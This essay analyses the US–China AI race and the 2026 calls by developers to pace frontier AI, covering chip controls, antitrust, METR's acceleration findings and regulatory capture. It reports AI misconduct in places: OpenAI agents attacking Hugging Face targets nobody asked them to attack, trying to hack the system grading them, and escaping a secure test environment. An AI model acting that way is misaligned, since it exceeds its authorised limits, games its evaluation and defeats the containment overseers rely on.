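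Chinese developers get the chips in several ways. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models in Southeast Asian data centres that contain chips they could not legally import. When Anthropic wrote about this in May 2026, US export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. In November Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips.

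US policy on selling chips to China has often been inconsistent. Nvidia has lobbied to sell China more advanced chips, and David Sacks, who led AI policy in the White House, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China more reason to make its own. This argument has some merit, since a customer that depends on a supplier has less reason to replace it. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before export controls began. It also quotes a Chinese technology executive who said getting restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference.

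Astral Codex Ten contrasts chip policy with the safety rules that companies say would make the US lose the race. Its author estimates that the testing and disclosure laws proposed in 2025 would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. With that added cost, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as big as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as big. The author thinks a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of one to two years.

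These figures can be used to estimate how much each policy would shorten the lead. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same number of months. Reducing the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times would then shorten the lead by about 0.9%, or three to six days. If direct sales eventually reduced the whole advantage to two to one, they would shorten the lead by 70%, leaving about four to seven months. The calculation is crude, because methods and talent matter too, but the difference between the policies is large enough to remain despite considerable error.

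The comparison doesn't apply to a pause. A six-month pause would shorten the US lead by up to six months, or by less if Chinese developers slowed down because they had less to copy. Someone can think the race is a very bad reason to reject safety tests but a serious reason to hesitate before pausing alone.

### The missile gap

The United States had hurried to catch up with an imaginary lead once before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that it was getting far ahead in nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these warnings by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" and won the presidency in 1960.

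By 1961, new intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had just four ICBMs while the United States had dozens, as Obsolete recounts in its comparison with AI. The Kennedy administration expanded the American force anyway, and by 1967 the country had more than a thousand ICBMs. In 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs so quickly that it overtook the United States around 1970, and the missile gap that Americans had feared about ten years earlier became real.

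Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want more missiles, and Harold Brown, a later US defence secretary, complained that they built more whether America was building or cutting. But the American build-up also gave them a strong reason to hurry, and the American public had supported that build-up because of a missile gap that did not exist.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because outsiders can test Chinese models and have found them to be good. In 1960 Americans were wrong about what the Soviet Union already had. If they are wrong about China now, it is more likely to be about its government's intentions, which are harder to observe. Khrushchev's boasts are also a warning against taking a rival's stated ambitions at face value. A Chinese executive who says that his company will build AGI may be trying to impress investors.

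### Whose emergency is it?

If every American developer stopped training new models, Chinese companies would still improve theirs, though more slowly, because China would keep its researchers, its methods, the answers it had already collected and the chips it had already bought. Stopping would end the danger in a race among American companies alone, but not in a race that includes China, so the rivalry with China is not mainly self-generated. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it will pursue that aim whatever Anthropic does.

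The claim that there is no time is more self-generated, because it depends on how close China is and how fast it is moving. American companies and the US government contribute to both in different ways:

| What helps Chinese developers | Who could reduce it |
|---|---|
| Published methods and downloadable models | The companies that release them |
| Proof that a new approach works | Frontier developers, by holding back a release |
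| Distillation | Frontier developers, by detecting it, and the government, by penalising it |
| Sold and smuggled chips | Chipmakers and the government |
| Rented computing power abroad | Data centre owners and the government |

A single frontier developer has probably done little to help China catch up. According to the security agencies, DeepSeek drew on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so if one of these companies had closed, DeepSeek could have used models from the other three. Each company can truthfully say that China would be nearly as close without it, but this isn't true of the four together, because they supplied much of the material DeepSeek used.

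Anthropic did not choose to help Moonshot, so it is quite unlike Cohen's kidnapper. It is more like a person whose car is repeatedly stolen and used to rob banks. The owner isn't a bank robber, but after the third robbery people can reasonably ask whether the car was properly locked. A developer that knows rivals will distil its next model can foresee that releasing it will help them catch up, so it has a duty to protect the model as well as it can before citing their progress as a reason to hurry.

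Companies that cited China to oppose safety rules deserve more blame. If the blog's estimate is about right, the rules would have delayed them by days, so the race was a poor reason to oppose the rules. By repeating that everyone was racing, these companies also made it harder for people in either country to argue for restraint. At a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China advocating safety measures. That is one anecdote, but it matches the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

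The US government contributes to the race in more ways than any one company does, and has more power to stop. It can regulate every American developer at once, decide which chips may leave the country and pay for enough inspectors to catch smugglers. In 2025, the agency responsible for export controls had only about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls, according to Astral Codex Ten. Bessent says China is the reason America can't pause. Although his government doesn't control Beijing, its own policies do much to determine how long America could pause without falling behind.

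Going faster is also a doubtful remedy while Chinese developers can follow so closely. If each American advance reaches China within a few months, a faster American pace mostly brings both countries to dangerous capabilities sooner. Better security and tighter control of chips would lengthen the lead without speeding up American development, although China might react by putting more effort into its own research. Bessent's forecast is about what China would do if America paused alone, so it is poor evidence of how China would respond to an offer to pause together.

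## The 2026 calls to slow down by developers still competing

Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. In 2026 some of the leading American developers asked for a slowdown anyway, mostly on condition that others slowed too. They cite urgency as a reason to slow down, not to race. They say that AI is improving too fast for anyone to make it safe, and they want governments to slow the work that they themselves are doing. Slowing down would reduce this danger, which racing increases. But these companies produce much of the danger they describe, so people naturally ask why they don't just stop.

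### From June to November

In June Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, was starting to happen at the company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own software, up from less than 10% before early 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of a company document. Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress.

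In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. The letter's request is modest, because the signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible and did not ask for one to begin. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to a headline collected by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

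On 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel with an outline for a US law.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

One of the two reasons Amodei gave in September was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

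The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system grading their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

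He had not supported earlier proposals for a pause. He wrote that nobody could have used the extra time well in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk.

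This is a better argument for slowing down than saying that AI is dangerous, because it gives the extra time a purpose. But if researchers can only learn how to control AI by studying fairly dangerous models, somebody has to build those models first. Amodei can use the same argument to defend both Anthropic's past speed and its present caution, and critics can fairly ask how he would know if he had waited too long to slow down.

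The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), reveals more about Anthropic's own contribution. Amodei writes that Anthropic's example improves other companies' behaviour most when Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has tried to manage this tension for six years and has surely made mistakes.

His evidence for the good influence comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but it is a plausible way for one company to influence another.

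### What Anthropic does alone

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has since begun working with outside evaluators.

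In November he proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes further steps that he said Anthropic was taking on its own.

| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What depends on others |
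|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | It has begun | Governments would require it of other developers |
| A wait before a new frontier model helps to improve future models | 14 days, as an experiment | The law would require perhaps 60 to 90 days for much stronger models |
| Delays to training | At least six weeks for its next model | Companies and governments would limit the pace of the whole industry |
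| A broader slowdown or pause | None so far | Other developers would have to slow verifiably too |
| Agreements with China | None | Governments would negotiate them and check compliance |

As in Anthropic's safety framework, the unilateral steps are smaller than what Amodei wants from the whole industry. This is consistent with his view that only a coordinated slowdown would give developers enough time without sacrificing their commercial position or America's lead. But Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it thinks might be appropriate.

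Amodei makes one promise that doesn't depend on competitors. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This fits poorly with the company's usual defence that careless rivals would build powerful AI anyway, because they would still do so after Anthropic lost confidence in its own methods. By promising to stop, Amodei accepts that there are risks Anthropic shouldn't take even if someone else will. He doesn't say in that sentence what evidence would change his mind, so competitors and governments can't tell from it how close the company is to stopping.

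### Why competitors can't simply agree

In September Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law. In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two carmakers agreed to release new models less often, customers would lose the better cars that competition would have produced. An agreement to improve AI models more slowly looks similar.

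A safety rationale may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The court held that competitors can't justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Sharing safety research or agreeing on common tests would be easier to defend, because companies could still compete on the quality of their models.

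Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also argued that asking for a waiver proved the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

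The plaintiffs objected to companies deciding privately to give subscribers a worse product than competition would have produced. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They also said they had no objection to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That explains why Amodei wants the government involved, since the companies don't need to agree with one another if a law limits everyone's pace.

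The lawsuit also exposes a conflict between good ethics and cautious legal advice. By the interpersonal test, a developer can better defend racing if it is sincerely willing to stop when its rivals do. That willingness is useful only if the developer tells its rivals about it. But a company trying to start a cartel would also say "we will slow down if you do," so Anthropic's June statement is less reassuring to an antitrust lawyer than to someone worried about a race.

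Still, antitrust law explains less of the companies' behaviour than this may suggest. It restricts agreements, so any company can still slow down on its own. OpenAI also went ahead with the talks without an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest another way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Their accusation is hard to reconcile with the lawsuit, which appeared within a week of the first essay. But they may be right that companies could discuss much safety work without an exemption.

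### Has anyone slowed down?

The best evidence about Anthropic's speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores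 on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The headline figure is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

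METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may instead have been getting a one-off benefit from models that reason at length before answering, later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and AI agents weren't yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025.

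If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up, Amodei's first reason has less support, because there is less evidence that AI is speeding up its own development in a way that will compound. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. But it had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, including researchers' accounts of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon independently make important contributions to training.

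Readers can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but in giving it Anthropic acknowledges that what it knows could help its rivals go faster. The company therefore can't consistently say that its own work makes no difference to the race.

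Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. The company's public risk report in August had put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

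A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety framework. The company considers AI to have dramatically accelerated progress when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Shortly before METR reported, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already had. In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

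This doesn't prove that Amodei ignored his own advice, because most of the acceleration happened before his September essay, and he gave that acceleration as a reason for writing it. To find out whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards, METR would need to compare the company's pace before and after September, over a longer period than the seven weeks it had.

The main evidence that Anthropic did slow down is the training delay. Amodei wrote in November that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company used the time mainly to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" when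 the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

A six-week delay before pretraining is a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it is small compared with the acceleration. At twice its earlier speed, Anthropic makes two years' worth of progress in a year. If it lost all six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth (46 ÷ 52 × 2). The actual loss is probably smaller, because researchers can work on other things while they wait.

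OpenAI's record is also mixed. In September Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. That same week Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. These were real sacrifices, on top of the pause in August. But by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public but did not necessarily slow the research behind the next model.

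Both companies have held back particular models when they thought safety required it, which is part of what Amodei means by pacing. Neither has shown that its overall progress is slower than before the calls began. The companies' willingness to lose some money makes the calls look sincere, but the calls have probably done little so far to delay dangerous capabilities.

### "The labs could choose to stop"

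After METR's report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made the obvious objection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He wrote that the world was running out of time but that things didn't have to go this way, because governments could stop the developers and "the labs could choose to stop".

Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks people can build it safely. He partly disagrees with Bessent on China, arguing that America's advantage is large enough for developers to take reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China, such as tighter export controls. Mowshowitz agrees on this.

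This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants all American development to stop at once, but a weaker one to someone who asks why Anthropic in particular doesn't slow down more. If Anthropic dropped from first place to second, its American rivals would still be ahead of China, so the authoritarian danger would hardly change. Anthropic would lose some revenue and influence, and its rivals would have one less reason to hurry.

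Amodei gives critics some support in a footnote to the November essay, where he says that Anthropic can still improve other companies' behaviour when it is not the leader, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026) takes up this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, which encourages others to do both, and that this is a poor trade-off if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate.

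Whether Anthropic should drop back depends on how much influence it would lose by falling behind and how much its lead speeds up other developers. Amodei names both effects, but neither he nor Mowshowitz weighs one against the other. Amodei has more of the relevant evidence, including what competitors' former employees say when they join his company. It would be fair to expect him to publish an estimate, since he is asking the public to accept the risks of his strategy.

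### Regulatory capture

Many critics think the calls are a way to keep competitors out through regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public come to protect established companies instead. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell cheap generic drugs. It objects especially to restrictions on open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. In July, nearly every major technology company except Anthropic signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect such models.

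Amodei's proposals had been attracting this suspicion for months. In June he called for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks later called the November plan "regulatory capture". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' bid for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", business slang for building an advantage that keeps competitors away. Amodei had written about a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes a request for a broad exemption, which would be much easier to abuse. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust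 law has to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

The political scientist Dave Karpf makes a subtler version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring all developers to accept embedded evaluators would make competitors bear costs that Anthropic had already decided to take on.

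Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would remain independent. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

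METR's reports partly test this fear. In the same month as Anthropic's stock market debut, METR announced that the company was moving faster than it had told the public. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish that. But Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish, and it is free to stop inviting evaluators whose findings it dislikes. Amodei's answer is that governments should require every frontier developer to accept evaluators, a requirement Karpf says is missing. Amodei proposed this in September and included it in his outline for a law in November.

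Anthropic's answer to the general charge is that it has supported regulation for years even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. That shows persistence, but a company could persistently ask for rules that suit it. It is more useful to look at what each rule would do:

- Embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic little, since it already has them, so its support for requiring them is weak evidence of sacrifice.
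- A speed limit that applied equally to everyone could preserve the leader's advantage. If Anthropic is two months ahead and every developer waits three months, Anthropic will still be two months ahead.
- Liability would cost it money. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the new law.
- He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress, which would expose Anthropic to more regulation.

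The last two are hard to explain as an attempt at capture. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would usually ask for legal immunity and a single lenient national standard. The charge of capture is therefore too broad to fit the whole plan, though it is a good reason to be suspicious of the antitrust exemption and of rules that would fall hardest on small developers. A rule can also be worth having even if it helps the company that asked for it, just as seat belt laws were worth having even though they presumably pleased seat belt makers.

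### A Cold War tactic

Some Chinese commentators have described the American calls for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic. They have some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's position could look to China like a request to accept second place permanently. In September he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, and in November he said the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

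Amodei would answer that his plan begins with restraint by American companies, before China has agreed to anything. He also welcomed the hotline that Washington and Beijing set up for reporting AI incidents. Both positions would be odd if his only aim were to weaken China. But he says openly that he wants America to stay ahead. Chinese officials can believe that his fears about AI are sincere and still reject a deal that locks in their disadvantage. American negotiators would probably have to offer China something it wants, perhaps access to some chips, in return for limits that both sides can check.

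### Does continuing to build weaken the warning?

People often take warnings more seriously when the speaker has something to lose by giving them. American courts sometimes apply the same idea. They normally exclude statements made outside court when offered as evidence of what happened, but they make an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. If a tobacco company announced that its cigarettes caused cancer, few people would doubt it just because the company was still selling them.

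The more likely a developer would be to warn of a danger that is not real, the less its warning should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei says. Suppose also that a company would give the warning 60% of the time if the danger were real. If warnings harm the company, it might give one only 10% of the time when the danger is not real, and hearing it should raise the person's estimate to 60%. If warnings also attract investors and keep competitors out, the company might give a false one 40% of the time, and hearing it should raise the estimate only to about 27%.

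Both effects are present in Anthropic's case. Saying that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful, which they like to hear. But Amodei wrote that incidents had happened at Anthropic too, and a few weeks before selling shares he asked for laws that would restrict his main product. METR's finding also counts against the theory that the company exaggerates for effect, since Anthropic had publicly understated how much it was accelerating. It might have had another motive for understating this, such as delaying when it had to announce that it had crossed its own threshold.

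Continuing to build is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because a developer might continue either because it doesn't believe in the danger or because it does but thinks stopping alone would only let someone worse take the lead. The public can learn more from how a developer behaves when slowing down is possible, such as whether it delays training voluntarily or supports a law that would cost it money.

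The exception for damaging statements also has a limit that fits these companies well. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had caught a man with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. He confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to someone else. The US Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. People often mix damaging admissions with remarks that shift the blame, and those remarks may be false even when the admissions are honest.

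In his essays, Amodei admits things that could hurt Anthropic, which makes him more credible. He writes that AI is becoming dangerous, that his own company has had incidents, and that being ahead accelerates the field. He also defends the company's right to continue, writing that a pause is infeasible and that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. Those claims may be true, but the admissions don't make them more credible, so they need their own evidence.

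Some of that evidence is in the parts of METR's report that Anthropic removed. Anthropic is right not to publish it, because it could help rivals go faster, but it could show it to a government. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic has little reason to refuse, since it is asking the government to slow it down.
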